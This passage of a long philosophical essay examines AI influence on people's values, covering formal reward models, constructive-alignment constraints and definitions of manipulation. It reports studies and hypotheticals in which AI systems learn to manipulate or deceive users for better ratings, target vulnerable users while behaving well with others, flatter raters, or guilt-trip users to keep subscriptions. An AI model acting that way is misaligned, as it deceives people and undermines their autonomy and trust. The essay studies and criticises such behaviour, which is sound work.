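Even good ways of changing can leave a person with different values. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who meets Suzy, a medical student who loves the Stoics. He follows her to Delaware, reads Seneca and falls in with her libertarian friends. If he had met someone else, he might have ended up with different values and been just as happy with them. Ideal reflection may also be path-dependent, meaning that the order in which a person meets ideas affects which values she ends up with. Gloor suggests this could happen if a person grows more attached to her principles each time she fits them together with her other judgements, because whatever she learned first would then have an advantage. For example, Maya might become devoted to distant strangers if she reads Singer first, and to her family and neighbours if she starts with a book about loyalty.

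Path-dependence is a serious problem for a theory of what Maya ought to value, because the theory then gives two answers. It matters less for a theory of which changes are acceptable, since she could develop in several good ways, just as she could do well in several careers. But path-dependence also gives power to whoever chooses the order of the arguments. A tutor could lead Maya to the conclusion he wanted by arranging honest arguments, and she would have approved of every one of them. Her wishes about change therefore have to cover who selects the arguments and why, as well as whether the arguments are good.

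A person may also come to reject her old wishes for good reasons. For example, a young man from a strict sect might want his values to change only through scripture and his elders' advice. If an unbeliever's kindness at university then makes him doubt what the elders taught him about unbelievers, that change goes against his old wishes. The idealised version of the view can allow the change if he would have trusted the elders less once he knew how little they knew about outsiders. But if he would have deferred to them even with full information, this version has to count the change as a failure, although most people outside the sect would call it growth.

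One of Ammann's readers argued the opposite, that we should never want our deepest values to change. On this account, apparent changes of values are changes in how we pursue fixed ends, which include wishes about how everything else should change. The reader conceded that real people are not coherent enough to have such fixed ends. The young man's wishes about how to change were also open to change.

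### Small steps, parallel reflections and a way back

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that we could idealise ourselves in small steps, with the self at each step approving the next. Yudkowsky answers the charge of circularity in a similar way. We can ask what Fred would count as wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, rather than if he were wiser, and then put the question again to that improved Fred. Small steps would help the young man from the sect, because his old wishes allow him to ask his elders hard questions, and their answers may affect how much he trusts them.

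A series of small changes can also add up to a terrible one. One of Ammann's readers mentioned a thought experiment in which a pill makes a person 1% more like a mass murderer and earns him a million dollars. Each pill makes him more willing to take the next. The lawyer's drift was a milder version of this. It would help to look back now and then at the whole change, as she does when her classmate shows her the old letter.

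A person's earlier self should not have a veto over later changes. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, but their disgust would not have been evidence that the country had got worse. An earlier self seems more useful as a source of objections for the later self to answer.

Parallel reflections are a way to test for path-dependence. If many copies of a person started from the same place, met the same ideas in different orders and agreed in the end, the order probably did not matter much. Where they disagreed, they might still agree about what to avoid. Carlsmith, for example, doubts that many of his possible selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. He also imagines a group of copies watching over one who explores a risky idea. Nobody can make such copies yet, but Maya could compare her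 views with those of old friends who cared about the same things at twenty and have since lived differently. Agreement would not be conclusive, because a seductive enough argument might persuade every copy.

The remaining reply is to keep changes reversible. Yudkowsky wants an AI to leave options open where humanity's future wishes are unpredictable, and Ammann's test favours changes that a person can still redirect. Mistakes then do less harm, so Maya's earlier wishes need not be very precise or wise. She can try a month of volunteering, or even a month with the companion program if a blunt friend will check on her afterwards. Some changes, such as parenthood, cannot be tried for a month and then undone, but new parents can still keep friends who knew them before and are willing to tell them what they have stopped caring about.

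## The view that AI influence on preferences should be limited by formal rules

Developers train many AI systems with numerical rewards, and behaviour that earns more reward becomes more common. An engineer building Maya a safer companion program therefore could not just tell it to respect her wishes about change. Some AI researchers have tried to limit influence with mathematical rules about what a system may gain by changing people.

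A system rewarded for satisfying people can either give them what they want or change their wants to match what it provides. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant learned during training that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging good habits, so it soothes her, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt. She is truly satisfied, although this outcome might have horrified her when she made the original request.

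A model can learn to manipulate users without anyone intending it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. The experiment shows that this kind of training rewards manipulation, but because the users were simulated, it does not show how easily real people would be manipulated.

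### Scores that change with the person

The standard model of a system that learns from reward is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in (S), a set of actions (A), a rule for how actions change the world (T), and a reward function that scores what happens (R). A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Since R never changes, using this model means assuming that people will always judge the same events the same way.

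Carroll and colleagues replace this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

The new element, Θ, is the set of cognitive states the person could be in, and θ is any one of them. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from θ to θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score the person would give this event if she were in state θ. Her scores can therefore differ from state to state, and in one state she can score events that happen while she is in another. For example, a sober man can judge what he does when drunk.

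The cognitive state θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods for learning what people want cannot cleanly separate them. A change in θ may therefore be a change of values or just passing hunger.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy gets the highest score from every version of the person. Somebody then has to decide whose scores count before anyone can say what the system should do.

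### Whose scores should count

Suppose Maya is generous, but her app could make her thrifty. The app acts twice, and each time it can leave her alone or influence her. If it influences her the first time, she is thrifty by the second. Otherwise she stays generous. Generous Maya gives 1 point to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Thrifty Maya would give 0 to being left alone and 5 to being influenced, because she enjoys the app's savings tips.

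| Whose scores count | App leaves her alone twice | App influences her twice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward: Maya as she is at each step | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Final reward: Maya as she is at the end | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Initial reward: Maya as she was at the start | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Natural-shift reward: Maya as she would have been without the app | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

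Real-time reward creates an incentive to make people easier to please. The app loses a point at the first step but gains more than that at the second. Recommendation systems that learn to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

The incentive grows stronger over longer periods. If thrifty Maya gave influence only 1.1 points, influencing her would earn 1.1 points over two steps, compared with 2 for not influencing her. Over twelve steps, it would earn 12.1 points, compared with 12. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two selves, where the influenced self can't change back. If the influenced self can average more points per step than the original self ever could, real-time reward will favour influence over a long enough period.

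Real-time reward can even favour influence that every version of the person opposes. In another of their examples, the person's original self gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while her influenced self gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Both selves prefer that the system leave her alone. But over two steps, influencing her once and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 25 = 25 points, while leaving her alone throughout earns 5 + 5 = 10. Influence earns more because the influenced self scores both options higher. This comparison assumes that a point from one self is worth the same as a point from the other, which is as doubtful as assuming it of two different people.

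Final reward is even more permissive, because it ignores what the person thought along the way. The usual argument for it is that people judge best in hindsight, but in Maya's case the app has chosen the preferences she will judge by. Language models are commonly trained in a somewhat similar way, on people's ratings of finished answers, and a model can earn a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding information from her.

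Initial reward protects Maya here, but it can also trap people in their earlier preferences. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

Initial reward can also favour changing someone. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, badly wants to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. An assistant that goes by his initial scores will push him to become one. He then hates being a poet, but the assistant keeps him one and still scores well, because his later hatred of poetry doesn't count towards the score.

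Natural-shift reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the system. This allows for changes that would have happened anyway, but not for help in becoming better than that. It would also push Derek into poetry, since he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. The results also depend on a forecast of how the person would have changed. If Maya would have become thrifty by the second step anyway, the bottom row of the table changes, and influencing her twice beats leaving her alone by 5 to 1.

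Another approach is to make the system short-sighted, so that it considers only the next step. A short-sighted app would not try to influence Maya, since it would immediately lose a point for doing so. But some influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today but loses readers' trust later, and only a system that looks further ahead will take that loss into account. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. If a video site picks each video by how long it expects the user to stay, and keeps retraining on the results, it may end up planning whole sessions.

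Developers could instead pick one self and use only her scores, as in Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, but they would need another theory to choose that self.

### Giving every self a veto

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that avoids choosing between selves. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every self the person could become finds it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In symbols, where EU_θ is the expected total score by the lights of self θ, a policy π passes if

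EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ.

Influencing Maya twice fails this test because present Maya gives it 0 points and inaction 2, even though thrifty Maya gives it 10 and inaction 0. Influencing her only once also fails, because present Maya gives that 1 point, which is still less than she gives inaction.

Among the policies that pass, the rule selects one that can't be improved for one of the person's selves without making it worse for another. The rule sometimes permits a good deal of influence. Suppose Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore argue for either career.

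Most cases are harder for the rule. Inaction always passes, because the test compares every option with inaction. Any other option needs the consent of every self, so a single self who likes inaction best can block everything else. Selves that the system could produce but never does also get a veto. Suppose an assistant could introduce Maya to the food bank, and could also brainwash her into despising charity. The brainwashed Maya would think the introduction worse than inaction, so the rule would forbid it, even if the assistant was never going to brainwash anyone. A more powerful system could produce more kinds of people, so it would face more vetoes.

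Carroll and colleagues admit that the rule is very cautious. They suggest that if it permits only inaction, developers might ask whether they should build the system at all. That is good advice for an app that secretly makes people thrifty. But people go to a tutor or a therapist because they want to change, and an AI tutor would often be of little use if any one of a student's possible selves could veto it.

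### What the scores leave out

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. A recommendation system can leave him alone, which he scores at 10, or show him conspiracy videos, which he scores at −100. The videos would turn him into a believer, who would score being left alone at −100 and more videos at 100. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can leave her alone, which she scores at 10, or nudge her to exercise, which she scores at −100. Exercise would energise her, and she would then score being left alone at −100 and further nudges at 100.

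Carroll and colleagues point out that the two cases are mathematically identical. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana, but a rule based only on mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike. They conclude that the structure of the problem may not be enough to determine the right answer.

Adding more detail to the model would help. Bob could score deceptive videos lower than honest ones, and Maya could score secret experiments lower than an invitation from the food bank. But the model would still have no direct way to express a wish about how one's values change. A person can only score events, and her wishes about change show up indirectly, when some kind of influence turns out to be best by her scores. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score the move from one self to another. Someone with a growth meta-preference could then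 say that she would welcome becoming more generous through argument but reject the same change through flattery. That would bring the formal approach close to the view that a person's earlier wishes decide, and it would share that view's problems.

### Constructive Alignment

Later work has mostly looked for a standard for deciding which changes to accept. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues want AI systems to follow "legitimate" changes in people's moral judgments and ignore those that come from inattention or bias. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a proposal by Klassen and colleagues to judge people's satisfaction over a whole course of events instead of after each output. This would catch some harms that build up slowly, but somebody still has to decide which self's satisfaction counts.

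Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, offer a fuller set of rules. They think AI systems cannot avoid influencing people's preferences, so the aim should be to govern that influence. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. A student may want to keep watching videos, plan to get up early, think of herself as a serious scientist, and value knowledge at the same time.

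Their model also separates the person's beliefs from her preferences, and the system's actions from the way designers present them. The system tries to improve its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only within five constraints. Kanwal and Tran call these constraints "meta-preferences", though the term ordinarily refers to preferences the person holds. Here designers impose them on the system, and Maya might not share any of them.

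- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between the layers. D_coh(θ_t, s_t) measures how strongly the layers disagree at time *t*, given the person's situation and beliefs *s_t*. The total, J_coh = D_coh(θ_0, s_0) + γ·D_coh(θ_1, s_1) + γ²·D_coh(θ_2, s_2) + …, must not exceed a limit ε_coh. The number γ is at most 1, and a smaller γ makes later conflict count for less.
- **Reflective endorsement** limits later regret. D_refl(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied the person is, at the final time *T*, with the whole course of events τ. It is high if she would then prefer some readily available alternative. It must not exceed ε_refl.
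- **Bounded influence** limits how far the system moves a person's preferences from a baseline. Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π0[θ_t]) is the distance at time *t* between her expected preferences under the system's policy π and under a baseline policy π0. The sum of these distances must stay within a budget *B*, and no single one may exceed δ_max.
- **Epistemic integrity** forbids the system to make the person's factual errors worse, on average, where those errors affect what she wants. It does not cover moral disagreement.
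- **Empowerment under uncertainty** tells the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what she really wants.

### How the constraints handle Maya

Epistemic integrity works well where it applies. It would stop an assistant from using a forged letter to turn a woman against her sister. But Maya's app might change her preferences without telling her anything false.

Inner coherence can favour the wrong route. Suppose that at the food bank Maya's layers disagree by 0.6 in the first month, 0.4 in the second and 0.1 in the third, as she has second thoughts and then settles them. With γ at 1, the total is 1.1. The companion program flatters her doubts away, so her layers disagree by only 0.1 in each of its three months, for a total of 0.3. If the limit is 1, the rule forbids the food bank and allows the flattery. A smaller γ would reduce the total but leave the early doubts with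 the most weight. Designers could raise the limit, but that would also allow more harmful kinds of conflict.

People can also become coherent in more than one way. In an example from Kanwal and Tran, a person works for the sake of his family, but his longer hours begin to harm the family. They suggest that he should revise the practical goal to fit the deeper commitment. But he would satisfy the formula equally well if he stopped caring about his family.

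Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because manipulation may have shaped Maya's judgment by the time she looks back. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could collect her judgments over a period instead of at a single moment, but this does not help if the app has already changed her before the period begins. Their best reply is that a policy must satisfy all five constraints, so bounded influence might stop the app before it made Maya thrifty.

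The proposal therefore relies heavily on bounded influence, and the formula has some odd effects. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures how far the person is from the baseline at time *t*, not how far she has moved since the previous step. If δ_max is 0.3, the rule allows a shift of 0.3 overnight but forbids a shift of 0.4 over ten years. The budget also counts a change again at every step for as long as it lasts. With a budget of 10, a lasting shift of 0.1 breaks the limit after 100 steps, even if it is an improvement, while a shift of 1 that wears off after five steps uses only 5.

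Another problem is that the formula compares averages. A system equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes could leave her average position unchanged. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence in the earlier model avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities of all the courses a person's scores might take.

Better formulas could fix these faults, but it would be harder to make distance from a baseline reflect how the person changed. If an assistant told Maya about the food bank and she became generous there, this would use up as much of the budget as making her equally generous by secretly experimenting on her. Ammann's test of whether the person can steer the change would distinguish the two cases.

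### Choosing the baseline

Any measure of influence needs a baseline, the course a person's values would have taken without that influence. The usual baseline is what would happen if the system did nothing. Kanwal and Tran object to the veto rule partly because, they write, inaction leaves a person's scores unchanged. That is not quite right, because friends, employers and other experiences can still change people in the model a great deal while the system does nothing.

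The lawyer who drifted away from legal aid would have taken on the partners' values even if she had never used an assistant, so on a no-intervention baseline her drift involves no AI influence. An assistant that found her old letter and asked whether she still agreed with it would be pulling her away from that baseline, and a strict limit would discourage it from asking. Kanwal and Tran recognise this sort of problem, saying that a no-intervention baseline is useful for limiting manipulation but inadequate where a person's existing course reflects discrimination, addiction or violence.

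For many systems, it is also unclear what would count as inaction. A news site, for example, has to put something at the top of the page. In their example about misleading headlines, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, because a site that ranked stories by readers' votes might show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If the default were sensational stories instead, showing serious news would be the influence that needed justifying.

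Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines, such as comparing an AI tutor with a human one. This seems fairer, since we expect tutors to change their pupils. But a tutor at a strict religious school and one at a progressive school will move a child's values in different directions, so choosing either as the baseline already decides much of what counts as too much influence.

Even if people agreed on a baseline, nobody could observe it directly, because the same person cannot live through a year both with and without the assistant. Researchers could randomly assign some people to use the assistant and others to go without it, then compare the two groups. This would estimate the average effect, but not the effect on Maya. It would also become less informative as assistants spread, since people without one would still have friends and colleagues influenced by theirs.

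### Assistants that hold people to their past

A system can also do harm by keeping people close to what they used to value. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this with a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. A user's values V, her assistant's picture of those values M, and the values that best fit her surroundings E are all points in a space. In the simplest version, with one user, they change as follows:

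rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the user towards its model of her with strength α, and experience pulls her towards what fits her surroundings with strength *w*. The assistant updates its model at speed λ, so the model is always somewhat out of date while she is changing.

If the surroundings change at a steady speed, the user ends up behind them by (α + λ)/(λ*w*) times that speed. With the simulations' default settings, where α and λ are 0.1 and *w* is 0.05, she lags by 40 times the speed of change. Without the assistant's pull, she would lag by 20 times. Tomašev and colleagues prove that in this model the total error always grows with α, so any fixed strength of influence above zero adds to the error. Faster updating, with λ at 1, would reduce the lag from 40 times the speed of change to 22.

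In the larger simulations, people with strongly anchoring assistants took much longer to recover from a sudden change in their surroundings, and they did not recover from an extreme one. Their assistants were out of date in the same way they were, so the two agreed. People in the model trust an assistant that agrees with them, so they kept using it.

The result depends partly on the model's assumption that assistants can only pull people back towards their past and never show them anything new. Given that assumption, it is not surprising that less influence is always better. A good assistant might instead have introduced George to a hobby he had never considered.

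The model also measures success by how well people's values fit their surroundings. Tomašev and colleagues say that this is not an ethical claim, and that resisting one's society can be a moral necessity. If so, it is not always a fault for people's values to lag behind their surroundings. An assistant that kept reminding the lawyer why she had wanted to practise law would have slowed her adaptation to her firm.

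## What separates persuasion from manipulation

An assistant could remind the lawyer why she chose her profession by showing her the old letter, or it could tell her every evening that her younger self would be ashamed of her. Both might move her values equally far in the same direction, so a limit on how far her values may move wouldn't distinguish them. Many people would call only the nightly shaming manipulative, but philosophers disagree about why.

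Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and with coercion, which leaves no acceptable alternative. A lot of ordinary influence is neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mentions dressing up for a job interview, which gives the interviewer little reason to think anything about how the candidate usually looks. It would be odd to call this manipulation, so a definition must cover only some of the influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion. Mele's idea that manipulation bypasses deliberation is too narrow because it leaves out nagging. A parent who gives in to nagging has usually thought about it a good deal.

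### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. For example, a shop might work out from a woman's messages when she is lonely and show her advertisements then. She can't allow for this influence because she doesn't know about it. The definition also separates manipulation from coercion, because coercion works only if the victim is aware of the threat, such as a mugger's gun.

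Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies that some manipulation is open. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, Janice plans a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another example, Zaire, who works in online marketing and has no plans to have children, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision.

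Defenders of the hidden-influence view can answer that someone who sees an influence can weigh it like any other fact, so the decision is still hers. This answer is more convincing about Janice than about Zaire, who has seen through the advertisements and still finds her wishes changing.

Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to stay hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride is no longer manipulating him once the buyer notices. Whether the salesman is manipulating would then depend on how alert the buyer is. Defenders of this requirement could require only an attempt to hide the influence, but Zaire's advertisers were hardly trying to hide anything from her.

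### Mistakes and carelessness

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. In his view, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him false beliefs and making him jealous without cause. The definition also covers guilt trips that are done openly, if the guilt is excessive.

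Noggle meant the influencer's own ideals, whereas some later philosophers prefer an objective standard. A preacher might sincerely believe that the world will end on Friday and terrify his congregation. Their terror is appropriate by his own ideals, so he manipulates them only if the standard is objective.

Pressure is harder for this approach to explain. A teenager can nag a parent for a new phone without causing any false belief or unsuitable emotion. In the 2025 version, the Mistake Account, Noggle argues that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that people who give in to manipulative pressure mistakenly act against their own better judgment. But the parent may reasonably decide that a quiet house is worth buying a phone for. In that case, either the nagging was not manipulative or manipulation does not require a mistake.

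On Klenk's own definition, an influencer acts manipulatively if he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and doesn't care whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. This definition covers Zaire's advertisers and explains what is suspicious about a website that keeps whichever wording sells the most. It also covers many parents of small children, which Klenk accepts because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong.

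A devoted campaigner may be a counterexample to Klenk's definition. He takes great care to show people the real reasons for supporting his cause and equal care to hide the reasons against it. He is not careless about whether his method reveals reasons for doing what he wants, so he does not manipulate anyone under the definition, read literally. Klenk could require care about the whole balance of reasons, but that would be a more demanding definition.

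### Semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a test designed for AI. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Under these conditions, she has all the relevant information available to humanity, such as what is on the public internet, and enough time to think about a choice of that difficulty.

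Deception is defined in a parallel way, with beliefs in place of choices. Suppose Maya thinks it 60% likely that a charity's programme works, and would say 70% under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that lowers her estimate to 50% or raises it to 95% is deceptive, because it leaves her further from 70% than she started. A deceptive statement may still be literally true. Tarsney's example is a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes, knowing that everyone will.

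The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney does not assume that the person reasons well or draws the right conclusions. Researchers could therefore approximate these conditions with real people, without first deciding which values are correct. Tarsney wants to avoid a standard based on what is actually good for people, because a system following it might exaggerate the psychological benefits of giving to charity to make up for our selfishness.

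Tarsney's account requires neither intention nor covertness. A political campaign's language model might mislead voters without anyone on the staff intending it, and voters can be misled by messages they recognise as propaganda. He also argues that AI should meet stricter standards than people, because it can produce persuasive content on a much larger scale.

If we define manipulation by its effects, innocent errors count as manipulation too. A conscientious doctor who has missed a new study may steer her patient away from what he would choose if he knew about the study. Calling her manipulative seems wrong, though it may be sensible to judge a medical chatbot by its effects.

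The test is also harder to apply to changes of values than to ordinary choices, because somebody has to decide whether to ask Maya before or after the app has changed her, just as the designers of formal rules had to decide whose scores to count. Even for ordinary choices, Tarsney estimates that testing a single model properly would take at least thousands of hours of human work. He therefore suggests training other AI systems to detect misleading statements and add the missing context.

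### Four ways to influence Maya

These definitions give different verdicts on four attempts to influence Maya:

- A charity shows her a film about hungry families and says openly that it hopes to move her to give.
- An essayist sends her sound arguments for giving, without mentioning that the charity pays him for each new donor.
- A companion program praises her kindness every evening, because its makers found that praise keeps customers subscribed.
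- A campaigner gives her a dossier in which everything is true, but he has left out two studies in which the charity's programme failed.

| Is it manipulation? | Film | Paid essayist | Flattery | Dossier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | No | Yes, if hiding a motive is enough | Yes, unless she realises why it praises her | Yes, if she could not easily tell that it was selective |
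| Noggle: inducing a mistake | No, if her pity suits the facts | No | Yes, if the praise is undeserved | Yes, if it makes her overrate the charity |
| Klenk: careless influence | Only if the makers did not care what it showed her | Only if he would have used bad arguments as readily | Yes | Probably not |
| Tarsney: away from what she would endorse | Only if she would not endorse giving | Only if she would not endorse giving | Only if she would rather cancel | Only if the missing studies would change her mind |

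On Klenk's account, whether the film manipulates Maya depends on why the charity chose it, which she cannot see. One charity might choose a film because it shows what hunger is like, and another might choose the same film because test audiences cried. Only the second would be manipulating her, although she would see and feel the same things in both cases.

The essayist's case is difficult because Maya can check sound arguments without knowing who paid for them. But the essayist also chose which arguments to send, and if she had known he was paid, she might have looked for the ones he left out. A hidden motive matters largely because it can keep the reader from realizing that the arguments were selected, so his case is more like the dossier if he left out anything important.

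The definitions differ most on the dossier. It is not manipulative by Tarsney's test if Maya would still give after reading the two studies, but it may be by Noggle's, because it leaves her with too high an opinion of the charity. Her expectations also seem to matter. A barrister's closing speech is equally one-sided, but the jury knows that another barrister will speak for the other side. Patricia Greenspan's view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, could explain this. She thinks that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between two people, and those terms are different for a barrister than for a trusted adviser.

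Flattery counts as manipulation under each of the definitions, but for different reasons, even though it looks like the easiest case. If the program praised Maya only for things she had done well, she would not be making a mistake, but its makers would still be indifferent to whether the praise was true.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

The makers of the companion program may have trained it only to keep people subscribed, without planning to flatter anyone, and flattery worked. If manipulation requires an intention to lead someone astray, it is unclear who manipulated Maya.

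Such a requirement seems too strict even for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron thinks it is enough for a manipulator to aim to get someone to do what the manipulator wants while being reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to. Children also seem to manipulate their parents before they can form complicated plans.

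One could drop the requirement of intention for machines, or keep it and conclude that machines cannot manipulate. Some philosophers take a middle position, that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. One could also blame designers who did not take enough care. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several grounds on which people could attribute an intention to an AI system: its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims, and the system's foreseeable effects, as in negligence law. These grounds help to decide who is responsible, but an engineer also needs to know what the system itself is doing.

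Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break that question into four parts:

- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. The companion program has one if subscriptions count towards its reward.
- **Intent.** A system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They say explicitly that this is not a claim about whether the system has a mind.
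- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- **Harm.** One proposal counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it, which requires a baseline.

An incentive to manipulate people is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on the incentive, and an untrained system could behave manipulatively by chance. Researchers could look for intent by changing the situation and seeing whether the system adapts. For example, if Maya stopped responding to praise, the companion program might start telling her how lonely it would be without her. That would suggest it was trying to keep her subscribed, not just repeating pleasant phrases.

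A system with no settled aim can therefore do much of what manipulators do. A language model may copy guilt trips from its training text, without any plan, and leave Maya as misled as a schemer would. Whether to call this manipulation is partly a choice of words. The difference between copying and planning still matters, because a system that plans is likely to find a new tactic when its developers block an old one.

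In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding in order to achieve a goal. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about where the line between the two falls.

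The charity's film fits neither description, since it is open but not an argument. The paid essayist may fit both, since his arguments are sound but Maya doesn't know his aim. Bengio and colleagues also say that AI can have unintended manipulative effects. This fits awkwardly with a definition that mentions achieving a goal, unless the goal can be as simple as keeping users engaged. Experiments on AI persuasion usually measure how far people's opinions move, which doesn't show whether reasons or tricks moved them.

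### Reaching the same belief anyway

Suppose that Maya would have read a good book next month and concluded that she should give more to strangers. Before then, an app sends her messages falsely suggesting that her friends secretly think she is selfish, and she reaches the same conclusion out of shame.

By most accounts she was manipulated, although she believes nothing about giving that she would not have believed anyway. Massimo Renzo's view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why. He thinks manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and can do so by getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason.

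Maya's reason for giving affects what she does later. If she gives because of the book's arguments, she has a reason to stop supporting a charity that turns out to be useless. If she gives because she is ashamed, she may keep giving to a useless charity to feel better, or stop giving altogether when she learns that her friends never thought her selfish.

Tests based on outcomes can miss this. If she would endorse giving under semi-ideal conditions, the app's messages do not count as manipulative with respect to that choice, though Tarsney's definition of deception still applies to what they suggest about her friends. A measure that compares her with how she would have been without the app may also show little harm, because she would have become generous anyway.

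Tarsney could reply that evaluators should look at many people and many choices. An app that uses shame will push some people towards things they would not endorse, even if it happens to push Maya the right way. This reply works for most apps, but not for a manipulator who always tries to serve people's considered wishes. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, so Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. He may well be justified, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation if he could. Tarsney's definition, however, would not count what Irving did as manipulation.

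A good outcome, like later contentment, is therefore only weak evidence that the influence was acceptable.

### Method, attitude or effect

These definitions differ over whether manipulation is wrong because of its method, the influencer's attitude, or its effect on the person. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) focuses on method, arguing that deception and lack of transparency always circumvent a person's rational decision-making. "Always" seems too strong, since Maya can still assess the essayist's arguments even if he doesn't disclose his pay. Klenk emphasises attitude, and Tarsney effect.

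Suppose two friends tell Maya the same true story about a hungry family, in the same words but with different motives. One wants her to understand what hunger is like, while the other just wants her to donate and would have lied if a lie had worked better. Maya has good reason to resent the second friend and trust him less, but she has no more reason to doubt the value she formed from his story than if the first friend had told it.

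Now suppose a sincere tutor, eager for Maya to see how urgent poverty is, sends her so many distressing accounts of it that she can no longer think clearly and agrees to everything he asks. He hides nothing and cares a great deal about giving her reasons. Although she has little reason to resent him, she has good reason to reconsider what she now believes.

For someone who wants to grow, then, the effect on her judgment seems to matter most. Her choices could be the same whether or not she was able to think. The influencer's attitude and secrecy matter too, but more as warning signs. A careless influencer will use bad reasons whenever they work better than good ones, and a hidden influence is hard for her to check.

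Sophie Gibert would object to looking for a single wrong. She argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that wrongful cases are wrong because they infringe some other right. If Gibert is right, Maya's complaint against the app might be about lies or experiments she never agreed to. But this would not tell her whether to keep the value the app gave her. Even if the messages infringed none of her rights, she would still have to find out whether she has any reason to be generous apart from the shame.

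## Whether moral revolutions are reflection or conformity

Shame can change a country as well as a single donor. Chinese families stopped binding their daughters' feet within about a generation, partly because the custom had begun to embarrass them, and almost everyone now thinks they were right to stop. If shame and imitation can bring about such a good change, perhaps people who want to grow should be less suspicious of conformity. But the change may have involved more reflection than it seems.

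### Revolution, reform and drift

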